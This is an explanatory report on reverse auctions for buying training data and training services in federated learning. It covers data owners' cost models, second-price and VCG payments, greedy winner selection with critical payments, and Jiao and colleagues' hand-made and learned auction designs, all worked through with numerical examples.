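# Reverse auctions for buying training data and model-training services in federated learning

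## What is a federated learning market, and why buy by reverse auction?

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations that hold it. Each of them trains a copy of the model on their own records and sends back the changed copy, and a server merges the copies into one. Because the training uses other people's devices and data, whoever wants the model has to give them a reason to take part, and money is an obvious one. In a federated learning market, some parties pay for training, others sell it, and a rule settles who deals with whom and at what price. One such rule is a reverse auction, also called a procurement auction, in which sellers compete by asking for less, instead of buyers competing by offering more as in an ordinary auction.

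### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name while working at Google. They had phones in mind: the text people type and the photos they take would make good training material, but much of it is too private to copy to a data centre. Their procedure, which the auction literature still builds on, repeats one round many times:

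1. The server picks some of the devices at random and sends each the current model, which is a long list of numbers (the parameters) that determine the model's answers.
2. Each device works through its own examples in small batches, often several times over, and adjusts the parameters after every batch to reduce the model's errors.
3. Each device sends its adjusted parameters back. The examples stay where they are.
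4. The server averages the returned parameters and starts the next round from the result.

The average is a weighted one. If device $i$ trained on $n_i$ examples and returned the parameters $w_i$, the new model is

$$w = \frac{\sum_i n_i w_i}{\sum_i n_i}.$$

Suppose three devices hold 100, 300 and 600 examples and return values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for one parameter. The new value, weighted by number of examples, is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44, whereas a plain average would be about 0.37. The device with the most data has the most influence on the model, which is one reason buyers in these markets care so much about data size.

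McMahan and colleagues trained two models to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples, and averaged them. The average was bad when the models had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones it did better on the full training set than either model alone. This is why the server sends every device the same model at the start of each round. Letting devices do more work between rounds also cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with a method that averages after every step. McMahan and colleagues treated communication as the main constraint and computation on the phone as nearly free, which is reasonable for whoever runs the server but less so for the phone's owner, who pays for the battery.

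### What taking part costs a data owner

A data owner here means any person, device, group of devices or organisation that holds training data and could sell training done on it. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to join only while charging and on unmetered wi-fi, for a few rounds a day, so the cost to the owner is small. The cost is much higher when a buyer wants sensor readings from moving vehicles or scans that a hospital has spent years labelling.

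Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Toward an Automated Auction Framework for Wireless Federated Learning Services Market*, break a data owner's cost into three parts:

$$c = \underbrace{d\,\gamma}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{d\,\delta_l\,\delta_g\,M\,\alpha}_{\text{computation}} + \underbrace{c^{m}}_{\text{communication}}$$

Here $d$ is the size of the local dataset, $\delta_l$ the number of passes over it in each round, $\delta_g$ the number of rounds and $M$ the size of the model, while $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are the owner's unit costs. The data term includes cleaning and labelling, which often need human work. The communication term depends on the model's size, the number of rounds and the quality of the wireless link, so doubling the data doubles the first two terms but leaves the third unchanged. A buyer could work out some of this alone. Jiao and colleagues assume, for instance, that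 both sides know the state of the wireless channel. But the unit costs differ from owner to owner, and only the owner can see them.

The formula omits privacy, which matters because keeping raw data with its owner lowers the risk without removing it. McMahan and colleagues note that, for a simple language model that only registers which words occur, an update can reveal exactly which words someone typed. *Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning* (Tu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who joins the training as an ordinary participant and uses a generative model to learn about the other participants' data. People also mind such risks to different degrees, and *JSAM* (2026), a design for selecting and compensating data owners, accounts for those differences when calculating pay.

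The finished model often isn't enough reward for taking part, because its benefit comes late, is uncertain, and goes to everyone in the federation, including those who put in little (Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, 2025, *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*). A hospital with excellent records would spend computing power and accept a privacy risk largely to benefit participants with poor ones. Some participants free-ride, for example by returning the model they have just received, unchanged, as if they had trained it.

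### The parties

The buyer pays to have a model trained. Papers also call the buyer the data consumer, requester or service demander. The sellers are the data owners. The auctioneer collects the bids, decides who wins and sets the payments. In the market of Jiao and colleagues, a single platform is both buyer and auctioneer, and it also averages the models.

Other designs split these jobs up. *Auction-Promoted Trading for Multiple Federated Learning Services in UAV-Aided Networks* (Cheng, Liwang and colleagues, 2022) describes a market in which several buyers each want a different model. The data owners are whole districts, each a group of phones and vehicles that acts as one seller. Because the radio links between buyers and districts may be poor, each buyer also hires a drone, which flies to the district, hovers there until training ends, and does the averaging. The drone's operator is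 a separate seller with its own costs. A trusted third party, such as a mobile base station, acts as auctioneer. The paper compares this market to online shopping, where the customer chooses both a shop and a courier, and the best shop may not be the one with the cheapest delivery.

### Why not post a price?

The simplest way to buy would be to announce a price and take whoever accepts. Sellers would have no reason to lie about their costs, since they could only take or leave the price. The difficulty is choosing the price. For example, suppose a buyer values a training job at 20, and two data owners could do it, one at a cost of 6 and the other at a cost of 9. At a price of 5, neither owner accepts. At 12, both accept, so the buyer overpays and can't tell whose cost is lower. At 7, only the owner with the lower cost accepts, and the buyer gets a good price, but the buyer would need to know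 the owners' costs to choose 7.

Tu and colleagues review designs called Stackelberg games, in which the buyer announces a reward and the data owners then decide how much computing power to contribute. To choose the best reward, the buyer must predict how the owners will respond, which requires a good model of their costs. Jiao and colleagues therefore prefer an auction, which lets the owners report their own situation.

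Paying owners exactly the costs they report doesn't work either. The owner whose cost is 6 would earn nothing by reporting 6, and so would ask for more. If this owner knew that the rival's cost was 9, the best report would be just under 9. Without that knowledge, the owner has to guess. An owner who expects the rival to ask for 12 might bid 10 and lose the job to the rival, whose cost is higher.

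### A second-price reverse auction

The economist William Vickrey worked out the remedy for ordinary auctions. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* gives the version for buying, in which the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid. Bids are sealed, so nobody sees the others' before submitting. If both data owners bid their costs, the owner whose cost is 6 wins, receives 9 and gains 3. The other owner receives and spends nothing.

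The table shows whether the owner at 6 could do better with a different bid. It lists this owner's gain for four possible bids against a rival who bids 5, 7 or 9.

| Bid of the owner whose cost is 6 | Rival bids 5 | Rival bids 7 | Rival bids 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The honest bid of 6 does at least as well as any other bid in every column, and each of the others does worse in at least one. Bidding 8 or 10 never raises the payment, which is the rival's bid, but it can lose a profitable job. Bidding 4 can only add jobs that pay less than they cost, as happens against the rival at 5. Underbidding would also hurt the owner whose cost is 9, who could win by bidding 5 but would then receive 6 and lose 3.

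*How To Think About Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Roughgarden, 2010) gives the general reason, again for the ordinary auction. Once the other bids are fixed, each bidder in effect faces a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the reverse auction, the offer is the lowest rival bid, and a seller who bids honestly accepts it exactly when it covers their cost. The auction therefore keeps the merit of a posted price, while the competing bids set that price.

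Paying 9 for work that costs 6 isn't necessarily wasteful, because an owner who was paid its own bid and knew the rival's cost would have asked for nearly 9 anyway. The more serious weakness is collusion. If the owner at 9 agreed to bid 15 instead, the winner would receive 15 and the two could split the extra money. Cheng and colleagues, like most researchers in this area, assume that no such deals take place.

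### Four properties of a good auction

Papers on these auctions judge them by much the same list of properties.

An auction is truthful, or incentive compatible, if no seller can gain by bidding anything other than its cost, whatever the others bid. The second-price auction is truthful, as the table suggests.

It is individually rational if nobody loses by taking part. The winner above gains 3 and the loser breaks even.

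Welfare is the sum of surplus over all trades, where the surplus of a trade is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. In the example it is 20 − 6 = 14 if the right owner wins and 11 if the other one does. The payment does not change welfare, only how the buyer and seller split it. At a price of 9 the buyer keeps 11 and the seller 3; at a price of 7 they keep 13 and 1. Cheng and colleagues maximise what they call the buyers' overall revenue, which they define as value minus bids. With honest bids this equals welfare, which is 14 in the example, although a buyer who pays 9 keeps only 11.

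Finally, an auction is computationally efficient if the auctioneer can find the winners and payments in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of participants. This is trivial with one job and a handful of bids, but not when choosing one bid limits which others can win, as when two data owners want the same wireless channel.

### The VCG payment

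The second-price rule covers one job that one seller can do. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, extends it to any set of jobs and sellers. The auctioneer first finds the assignment with the highest total surplus, taking the bids as if they were costs. Call that surplus $F$. Then, for each winning seller $i$, the auctioneer solves the problem again with that seller left out and calls the result $F_{-i}$. The payment to seller $i$, whose bid is $b_i$, is

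$$p_i = b_i + (F - F_{-i}).$$

A winner receives its bid plus the amount by which its participation raises total surplus. In the example, $F$ = 20 − 6 = 14. Without the owner who bid 6, the job goes to the owner who bid 9, so $F_{-i}$ = 20 − 9 = 11. The payment is 6 + (14 − 11) = 9, as before.

Raising the bid $b_i$ doesn't raise the seller's payment as long as the assignment stays the same, because $F$ in the formula falls by exactly as much as $b_i$ rises. The seller can only change its gain by changing the assignment. That gain, the payment minus the seller's true cost, equals the surplus of the chosen assignment, calculated with the seller's true cost and everyone else's bids, minus $F_{-i}$, which the seller can't control. The seller therefore wants the auctioneer to choose the assignment with the highest surplus at the seller's true cost, and an honest bid makes the auctioneer do that.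 This argument requires the auctioneer to find the best assignment, not merely a good one. Where that takes too long, designers use a faster selection rule and a different payment, usually the highest bid with which a winner would still have won.

In this setting, "truthful" describes only the sellers. The buyer has a motive to understate its value. If the buyer in the example had reported 7, the owner who bid 9 would have been excluded, $F_{-i}$ would be 0, and the payment would be 6 + 1 = 7. Nisan shows that when VCG makes both sides truthful in a trade between one seller and one buyer, the buyer pays the seller's cost and the seller receives the buyer's value. With a value of 20 and a cost of 6, a third party would have to cover the difference of 14.

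VCG payments can also exceed what the model is worth, even when the buyer is honest. Suppose the job worth 20 needs the data of both owners, who bid 6 and 9. The surplus is 20 − 6 − 9 = 5, and it vanishes if either owner leaves, so each receives its bid plus 5, for a total of 11 + 14 = 25. Cong, Yu and colleagues (2020) add an adjustment to the VCG payments in *A VCG-based Fair Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning*. They prove that some adjustment can keep total pay within the model's revenue, with no owner losing out, if the auctioneer knows enough beforehand about the range of possible costs and data qualities. In the example, if the auctioneer knew that the two costs could not exceed 7 and 10, it could subtract 4 from each payment, leaving payments of 7 and 10, or 17 in total. Extra data often brings diminishing returns, and the problem is smaller when owners can replace one another,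 but a buyer who needs one particular hospital's data should expect to pay more for it.

### Reverse, forward and double auctions

In a reverse auction, data owners compete to serve a buyer by asking for lower payments. In a forward auction, buyers compete for a data owner by offering more. *A Bias-Free Revenue-Maximizing Bidding Strategy for Data Consumers* (Tang, Yu and colleagues) studies a forward auction where the auctioneer offers data owners one at a time and the winning buyer pays the best competing bid. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both submit prices and the auctioneer matches them, typically at a price halfway between the two.

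Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya call the reverse auction the most common type in federated learning, which makes sense when one organisation wants a model and many devices could help train it. In their 2024 survey, *Intelligent Agents for Auction-based Federated Learning*, Tang, Yu and colleagues found that reverse-auction research on helping buyers choose data owners assumes a single buyer. They criticised this assumption because many buyers in a working marketplace may want the same data owners at the same time. One exception is the work of Cheng and colleagues, in which the auctioneer has to divide districts and drones among several buyers at once.

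## What does a data owner put in its bid?

A bid for federated learning work has to include a description of what the data owner is offering as well as a price. Owners differ in how much data they hold, what it covers and how good their network connections are, so the cheapest offer may also be the least useful. The buyer can only pay for qualities described in the bids. If bids leave out data size, for example, the auction can't reward an owner for having more data.

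### A description with a price list

In Cheng and colleagues' market, each district can collect several types of data, such as traffic photos, temperature readings and motion records, and each buyer needs one type. A district's bid bundle therefore lists the data size it can offer each buyer and its sell-bid for that buyer.

| District A's bid bundle | Buyer 1 (photos) | Buyer 2 (temperatures) | Buyer 3 (motion) |
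|---|---|---|---|
| Data size | 8,000 | 12,000 | 4,000 |
| Sell-bid | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

The district's cost for each job is the data size times its private unit cost. Here the unit costs are 0.0003, 0.0002 and 0.0004, all within the range Cheng and colleagues simulate, and the district bids its true costs. Each buyer also submits the smallest dataset it will accept. If buyer 3 needs 5,000 records, the third offer is too small for it, whatever the price.

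A drone operator's bundle contains the drone's distance to each district, its capabilities (computing power and radio speed, for example) and a price for every combination of district and buyer. The district determines how far the drone has to fly, and the buyer's model determines what the service costs once it is there. If flying costs 0.03 per metre and the districts are 40 and 60 metres away, the flights cost 1.2 and 1.8. With service costs of 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0 for the three buyers, the honest price matrix is:

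| Drone's sell-bids | Buyer 1 | Buyer 2 | Buyer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| District A | 2.2 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| District B | 2.8 | 2.3 | 3.8 |

With ten districts and ten buyers, the operator has to submit 100 prices.

These prices are alternatives, because each district and each drone can take only one job. District A cannot offer photos and temperatures together at a discount, even if the same phones could collect both.

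### All-or-nothing packages

Cheng and colleagues use "bundle" for everything a seller submits. In auction theory, the word more often means a set of items that a bidder wants all of or none of. This report uses "package" for that second meaning.

In Jiao and colleagues' auction, the package is a set of radio channels. A data owner submits a price, a data size, a measure of how unusual its data mix is, and the channels it wants to use for sending its updates. In their example, the first owner asks for channels 1, 4 and 6, the second for 2, 5 and 6, and the third for 3 and 7. The first two both need channel 6, so at most one of them can win, while the third can win alongside either. Jiao and colleagues call such bidders single-minded because they accept no substitute for the channels they request. The second owner, for example, would turn down channels 2, 5 and 8.

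In *An Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning in Wireless Cellular network*, Le, Tran and colleagues (2020) let each phone user submit several bids, of which at most one can win. The buyer is a mobile base station with limited antennas and sub-channels (narrow slices of radio spectrum). Each bid specifies a number of sub-channels, a number of antennas, a local accuracy and a claimed cost. Because users request quantities rather than particular channels, their bids conflict only when total demand exceeds the supply.

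Local accuracy measures how thoroughly the phone trains in each round. At a level of 0.1, the phone has closed at least 90% of the gap between its starting point and the best fit to its own data, so a smaller number means more thorough training. Going from 0.5 to 0.1 takes about 3.3 times as many training steps per round, but in the model of Le and colleagues it cuts the number of rounds by 44%. A user with a slow connection may therefore prefer to train more in each round and transmit less often.

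The phones' offers contain nothing about their data. The base station values an offer only by its local accuracy, so it can value a phone with 50 photos as highly as one with 5,000. This doesn't show up in the simulations because every simulated user has the same amount of data. The valuation formula also seems to contain an error, since it multiplies the accuracy level by a constant, which, taken literally, rewards poorer training.

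### What the price has to cover

An honest price covers the owner's data, computation and communication costs, the three parts of Jiao and colleagues' cost formula. For example, an owner with 4 thousand examples that cost 0.5 per thousand to collect and label has a data cost of 2. If the buyer wants ten rounds with two passes over the data in each, the model's size is 0.1, and the owner's unit cost of computation is 0.25, then computation costs 4 × 2 × 10 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 2.

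The communication cost depends on the channels the owner asked for:

$$c^{m} = \beta\,\delta_g\,\frac{M}{R}\cdot\frac{\left(2^{R/(BC)}-1\right)BC}{h}$$

Here $\delta_g M/R$ is the time the owner spends transmitting, where $\delta_g$ is the number of rounds, $M$ is the model's size and $R$ is the transmission rate the buyer demands. The last fraction is the power needed to transmit at that rate with $C$ channels of bandwidth $B$ over a link of quality $h$, and $\beta$ is the owner's unit cost of energy. If $R$ is four times $B$, then $(2^{4/C}-1)\,C$ is 15 for one channel, 6 for two and 4 for four. If the rest of the formula multiplies to 1/3, communication costs 5, 2 or 1.33 respectively.

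The owner's total cost is therefore 9 with one channel, 6 with two and 5.33 with four. Asking for more channels lets the owner bid lower but makes a clash with another owner more likely. With twice the data and two channels, its cost would be 4 + 4 + 2 = 10, which is less than double because the last part doesn't depend on the amount of data. Cheng and colleagues include no such part in a district's cost, so twice the data costs twice as much. That is reasonable in their market, where the drone operator charges separately for handling the models.

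The costs that Jiao and colleagues use in their simulations suit phones better than hospitals. They draw the unit costs of data and computation from the same range, but multiply the computation cost by 5 passes, 10 rounds and a model size of 0.5, so computation costs about 25 times as much as collecting and labelling the data. For scans that radiologists have labelled by hand, the data would probably cost more than the computation.

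Le and colleagues count only energy in the cost of a bid. Halving the processor's speed doubles the time per training step but cuts the energy per step to a quarter, so a user minimizes its cost by running slowly and finishing just before the deadline. In their simulations, the cost of a bid falls as the base station allows more time.

### From data size to accuracy

The auctioneer also needs to know what an offer is worth to the buyer. Cheng and colleagues take the shape of their value function from Zhan, Li and colleagues, in *A Learning-based Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning*, who trained models on different amounts of MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and fitted a curve to the results:

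$$\text{accuracy} = 0.04308\,\log(1 + 138300\,x)$$

where $x$ is the number of images and the logarithm is natural. The curve gives 81% for 1,000 images, 91% for 10,000 and 98% for all 60,000. Each doubling of the data adds about 3 percentage points, so the same 1,000 images are worth much more to a buyer who has little data than to one who has plenty. The curve can't hold far beyond the data behind it, since it passes 100% at about 87,000 images. Zhan and colleagues themselves warn that accuracy also depends on the model and the quality of the data, and that it is hard to predict in advance.

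Cheng and colleagues apply this shape to each buyer's monetary value, which they set at $\alpha_1 \log(1+d)$, where $d$ is the number of 500-record blocks and $\alpha_1$ is between 8 and 12. For $\alpha_1 = 10$, the value rises from 24.0 for the smallest simulated district to 34.3 for the largest, which has three times the data. At a unit cost of 0.0003, the district's cost rises only from 1.5 to 4.5. Every buyer requires at least 5,000 records, which is the size of the smallest district, so every district in these simulations meets every buyer's minimum.

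### When the data is skewed

Cheng and colleagues assume that every district's data covers all the classes and has the same mix as everyone else's. Real data owners rarely match this. Researchers call data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed) when its mix differs from that of the whole population, and Jiao and colleagues measure the difference by the earth mover's distance. For each class $j$, they take the gap between its share of the owner's data, $P_i(j)$, and its share of the population, $P_a(j)$, and add up the gaps:

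$$\sigma_i = \sum_j \left| P_i(j) - P_a(j) \right|$$

Suppose a buyer wants a spam filter, and half of all email is spam. An owner whose mail is 90% ordinary and 10% spam has a distance of |0.9 − 0.5| + |0.1 − 0.5| = 0.8. The distance would be 1 with no spam and 0 with an even mix. For ten equally common digits, an owner who has only four of them, in equal numbers, has a distance of 1.2, the most that Jiao and colleagues let the buyer accept.

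They then predict the model's quality from the chosen owners' total data size $D$ and their average distance $\Delta$:

$$q = \alpha(\Delta) - \kappa_1 e^{-\kappa_2 (\kappa_3 D)^{\alpha(\Delta)}}, \qquad \alpha(\Delta) = \kappa_4\, e^{-\left((\Delta+\kappa_5)/\kappa_6\right)^2}$$

The first term is a ceiling that falls as the data becomes more skewed. The second is the shortfall from having too little data, and it shrinks as $D$ grows. Jiao and colleagues found the six constants by training a small image-recognition network on MNIST with just two data owners. With their constants, the formula gives these accuracies, with $D$ in the paper's own normalised units:

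| Average distance | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

Under this formula, a balanced dataset is worth more than one ten times its size at a distance of 1. A buyer who accepts the formula should pay a lot for balance.

The averaging is questionable, though. If one owner has only spam and another has the same amount of mail but no spam, each has a distance of 1, so their average is 1, even though their combined data is perfectly balanced. Two owners with only spam also average 1, so the formula predicts the same quality for both pairs.

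### Predicting a contribution before training

Both curves come from one easy set of images, and more recent experiments suggest that the effect of skew varies considerably by task. Jimenez, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning*, compared five training methods on six datasets and found that accuracy drops at particular thresholds, mainly when the skew is extreme, whereas in the formula of Jiao and colleagues it falls steadily from the start. They also found that patterns over time or place do serious harm, which a distance between class shares doesn't measure. In *The Impact of Federated Learning on Distributed Remote Sensing Archives* (2026), raising the skew to 80% lowered scores on satellite images only slightly. In *Fed-IGTD* (2026), which turns tables into images for training, accuracy on one dataset rose under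 moderate skew and then fell sharply. A buyer with a new task would have to fit the curve again, which means training models. Some markets don't even have a data size to put into such a curve. *FedMark-FM* (2026) covers markets for adapting large general-purpose models, where sellers may also offer documents for the model to look up or records of people's preferences.

Measuring each owner's contribution exactly is practical only when there are few owners. The standard measure, the Shapley value, averages what an owner adds to every possible group of the others. This takes one trained model per group, or about a million models for 20 owners, and *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) puts the practical limit at about 20 owners.

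A small trial run is more promising. In *Data Valuation and Selection in a Federated Model Marketplace*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2025) had three data owners, each with different classes, train on small samples in various proportions. They compared each combined sample with the buyer's test data using the Wasserstein distance, a general form of the earth mover's distance that works on the examples themselves. They approximated this distance without collecting the raw data, then used the distances and the trial results to fit a formula for accuracy. The formula explained 97% of the variation in accuracy among the combinations used to fit it and 74% among other combinations.

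The average of the owners' separate distances, much like the one Jiao and colleagues use, predicted accuracy less well once training had converged. Early in training, however, it was the average that tracked accuracy. Jiao and colleagues trained for only ten rounds, so the average may have worked better for them than the spam example suggests.

This is still thin evidence for using the combined distance in an auction. The distance was a weak predictor when the server merged models by the plain weighted average that most auction papers assume, but a good one under FedProx, a variant that keeps each owner's model close to the shared one. The trials were also large, with samples of up to 8,000 used to predict results at 15,000. Someone would have to pay for them before the auction chose any winners, and Li and colleagues leave pricing to future research.

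### What the auctioneer can check

The auctioneer assigns the channels and antennas, so a seller can't misstate them. In the market of Jiao and colleagues, the auctioneer also knows the state of the radio links, and a base station could presumably work out where a drone is. The auctioneer doesn't need to check the price if the payment rule makes honest bidding the seller's best choice, which a later section discusses.

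Data size and mix are hard to verify because the owner calculates both from records that nobody else sees. Cheng and colleagues treat the submitted sizes as accurate. Jiao and colleagues assume that owners never overstate their data size or understate their distance, and they class such a lie as an attack on the training. The local accuracy in the bids of Le and colleagues is no easier to verify, because it is defined relative to the best fit to the user's own data.

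Once training begins, the auctioneer can check some of what an owner has said about its data. *Whispers of Data* (2025) estimates an owner's class mix from its model updates, and on images of digits and faces the estimates were close to the true proportions for the common classes. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) scores contributions from the updates, without test data or anything the owners report. By then the auctioneer has already picked the winners, so such checks can affect only the final payment or the owner's chances next time. They also reduce the owner's privacy. *Whispers of Data* calls the data owner the victim, and a hospital, for example, may have good reason to keep its mix of diagnoses private.

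## How does a single buyer choose its sellers and set their pay?

When a buyer wants one job done, the lowest bid wins. A buyer hiring several data owners also has to decide when to stop, because each additional dataset usually improves the model by less than the one before, and at some point the next owner's bid exceeds the value its data would add. Winner determination then means finding the set of owners with the highest total surplus, which is the value of their combined data minus their bids. This is easy with a few owners but can be extremely hard with many.

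### A greedy auction

Suppose the buyer values one job at 10, two at 16 and three at 20, and three data owners with equally good datasets bid 3, 5 and 7 for one job each. The first job adds 10 in value, the second 6 and the third 4. A greedy assignment repeatedly makes the remaining trade with the largest surplus. It hires the owner who bid 3, for a surplus of 7, and then the owner who bid 5, for a surplus of 1. It stops there because the last owner bid 7 for a job that would add only 4. The total welfare is 8.

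Each winner receives its critical payment, the highest bid that would still have won. If the owner who bid 3 had bid a little more than 5, it would have come second. It would still have won with any bid up to 6, because the second job is worth 6. The same limit applies to the owner who bid 5, so both receive 6, and the buyer pays 12 for work worth 16.

VCG gives the same payments. Without the owner who bid 3, the best assignment hires only the owner who bid 5 and the surplus falls from 8 to 5, so the payment is 3 + (8 − 5) = 6. Without the owner who bid 5, the best surplus is 7, so the payment is 5 + (8 − 7) = 6. The two rules agree here because the jobs are interchangeable, which makes the greedy choice of the cheapest owners the best assignment.

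Diminishing returns also protect the buyer from overpaying. *Procurement Auctions via Approximately Optimal Submodular Optimization* (Deng, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) shows that with diminishing returns, VCG payments never add up to more than the buyer's total value. Each winner receives at most the value its job adds to the others' work, which is 6 in the example, and these amounts can't sum to more than the value of all the work together. The buyer who owed 25 for a model worth 20 lacked this protection because the two datasets were worth something only together.

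The greedy rule can miss the best set of sellers when their datasets overlap. Suppose a buyer can hire two owners and wants as many different patient records as possible. One owner holds records 1 to 4, another holds 5 to 8, and a third holds 2 to 6. The best choice is the first two, who together hold all eight records. The greedy rule picks the third owner first, because that owner has the most records, and ends with seven. *Budget Feasible Mechanisms* (Singer, 2010) notes that finding the best set of a given size is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The greedy rule, however, always gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

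The guarantee is weaker when the owners' costs count too. Deng and colleagues study a modified greedy rule that discounts the extra value of early hires, so the first owners chosen must have low costs relative to the value they add. If the best set is worth $V$ and costs $C$, this rule gets a surplus of at least about $0.63V - C$. For $V$ = 100 and $C$ = 20, that is at least about 43 out of a possible 80. For $C$ = 60, it is at least about 3 out of 40. No fast rule can guarantee a fixed share of the best possible surplus in every case.

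### When owners want the same channels

In the market of Jiao and colleagues, two owners who want the same radio channel cannot both win, which makes winner determination NP-hard even if every dataset has a fixed value. If each owner is a dot and a line joins any two who want the same channel, the auctioneer has to find the most valuable set of dots with no line between them, which is a standard NP-hard problem. With 50 owners there are about 10<sup>15</sup> possible sets. *Truthfulness with Value-Maximizing Bidders* (2016) notes that the problem stays NP-hard even when every bidder wants just one package.

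The greedy rule can choose the wrong sellers. For example, owner A wants channels 1 and 2, owner B wants channel 1, and owner C wants channel 2. Each dataset is worth 12 to the buyer, whoever else takes part, and A, B and C bid 2, 5 and 5. The greedy rule hires A for a surplus of 10, which leaves no channel for B or C. Hiring B and C instead would have given a surplus of 14.

The VCG formula doesn't work for this assignment because A's payment would be 2 + (10 − 14) = −2, so A would have to pay to work. The critical payment still makes sense. A wins as long as its surplus is at least 7, which allows any bid up to 5, so A receives 5.

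NP-hard problems can sometimes be solved exactly at the sizes that occur in practice. Le and colleagues solved their version of the problem exactly for up to 50 phone users, as a benchmark for their faster rule. A buyer with a few dozen bidders might do better to find the best assignment and pay by VCG.

### Why critical payments keep bids honest

The economist Roger Myerson found the general condition for a truthful auction, and Singer states it for procurement. Suppose that each seller has one private number, its cost, and that losers receive nothing. The auction is then truthful exactly when two things hold:

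- Selection is monotone: a seller who wins with some bid would also win with any lower bid, if the others' bids stayed the same.
- Every winner receives its critical payment.

When selection is monotone, each seller has a single threshold and wins if it bids below it and loses if it bids above it. The threshold depends only on the other sellers' bids, so it can set the winner's payment just as the lowest rival bid does in a second-price auction. A seller that bids its true cost then wins exactly when the payment covers that cost.

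Without monotone selection, there would be no such threshold. If a seller could win at 4 and at 8 but lose at 6, a seller with a cost of 6 would bid 8, because an auction in which nobody loses money must pay a winner at least its bid. Even with a threshold, if the payment rose with the winner's own bid, every winner would want to bid as close to the threshold as it dared.

This result lets researchers replace an unworkable exact search with a quick rule and still get honest bids. *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions* applied it to bidders who each want one particular package, and showed that a greedy rule with suitable payments meets the conditions. Jiao and colleagues use a version for sellers who report both a price and a data size, which requires that a winning seller would also win with a lower price or more data.

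The condition that each seller has a single price matters because a seller with several alternative offers, each with its own cost, might deliberately spoil one to win with another. This can happen in the auction of Le and colleagues.

### Jiao and colleagues' auction

Jiao and colleagues call their first design the reverse multi-dimensional auction. Once the owners have submitted the bids described earlier, the auctioneer proceeds as follows:

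1. It divides the owners into groups by distance, the measure of how skewed their data is. In the simulations, distances run from 0 to 1.2 and there are ten groups, so each group covers a range of 0.12. The auctioneer treats everyone in a group as having the distance at the middle of its range, for example 0.06 in the most balanced group.
2. It picks a group at random and removes any owner who wants a channel that an earlier winner already has.
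3. For each remaining owner in the group, it calculates how much the owner's data would add to the value of the model. It subtracts the bid and its own cost of handling the owner's updates, then divides by the number of owners who conflict with this one. It hires the owner with the highest result, removes those who conflict with the new winner, and repeats until nobody left would add any surplus.
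4. For each winner in the group, it runs the selection again without that winner. At every hire, it works out the bid with which the missing winner would have drawn level. The highest of these bids is the critical payment.
5. It moves on to another random group, until none are left.

Dividing each owner's surplus by its number of conflicts solves the problem with owners A, B and C. The count includes the owner itself, to avoid dividing by zero when an owner has no conflicts. A has a surplus of 10 and a count of three, which gives 3.3. B and C each have a surplus of 7 and a count of two, which gives 3.5, so the auctioneer hires them instead of A.

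The greedy rule's payments are less satisfactory. Suppose B had bid 12, the full value of its data. C would still have beaten A by 3.5 to 3.3, A would have dropped out because of the conflict, and B would have won with no rival left. B's critical payment is therefore 12, and so is C's. The buyer pays 24 for data worth 24 and gains nothing, whereas VCG would have paid B and C 9 each. A greedy rule may still select a seller at a bid far above the point where a better assignment would drop it, which raises that seller's payment.

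The groups come in random order so that an owner can't move its group forward by changing its bid. But a group with very skewed data may come first and take channels that better owners need. Jiao and colleagues name the random order as one reason why this auction falls short of the best possible welfare. The auction's running time grows at most with the cube of the number of owners, so it is practical for large auctions.

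The published payment step also seems to contain an error. When the rerun reaches an owner who conflicts with the winner left out of it, the procedure as printed pays the last bid it calculated, even if an earlier one was higher. When that happens, the winner receives less than its critical payment, and the theorem no longer applies. Paying the highest calculated bid would fix the error.

### A learned version

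In their second design, Jiao and colleagues replace the hand-made formula in step 3 with two neural networks. The first, a graph neural network, takes the graph of channel conflicts described above and combines information from each dot's neighbours to turn every owner's position into a list of numbers. The second combines these numbers with the owner's bid, data size, distance, and channel quality to give the owner a score. The auctioneer hires the highest-scoring owner, removes the owners that conflict with it, then scores the rest again and repeats.

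The networks learn by trial and error on simulated auctions. The reward for each hire is the welfare it adds, and training adjusts the scores to predict the total reward over several hires, not just the next one. This lets the auctioneer pass over an owner who looks good now but would prevent it from hiring several others. Jiao and colleagues used 5,000 simulated auctions for training and 1,000 for the final test.

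A learned rule could easily break monotonicity, so the design restricts what the network can learn. The signs of the weights on an owner's bid, distance and data size are fixed so that a lower bid, a more balanced mix or more data can only raise the score. After training, the auctioneer freezes the network and finds each winner's critical payment by rerunning the selection without that winner, as before. The argument for honesty also requires that an owner's bid not affect its rivals' scores. The printed scoring formula takes the whole list of bids as input, so it isn't clear that this holds.

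The simulations have 50 owners, each asking for two to six of 100 channels. The learned auction achieved higher welfare than the hand-made one, and both beat an older radio-spectrum auction based only on prices. The older auction selected the most owners and the learned one the fewest, which Jiao and colleagues describe as less fair. The learned auction's advantage was clearest when the buyer accepted very skewed data, because it was better at rejecting the worst owners. Using more groups raised welfare in the hand-made auction because the auctioneer could tell good data from bad more precisely.

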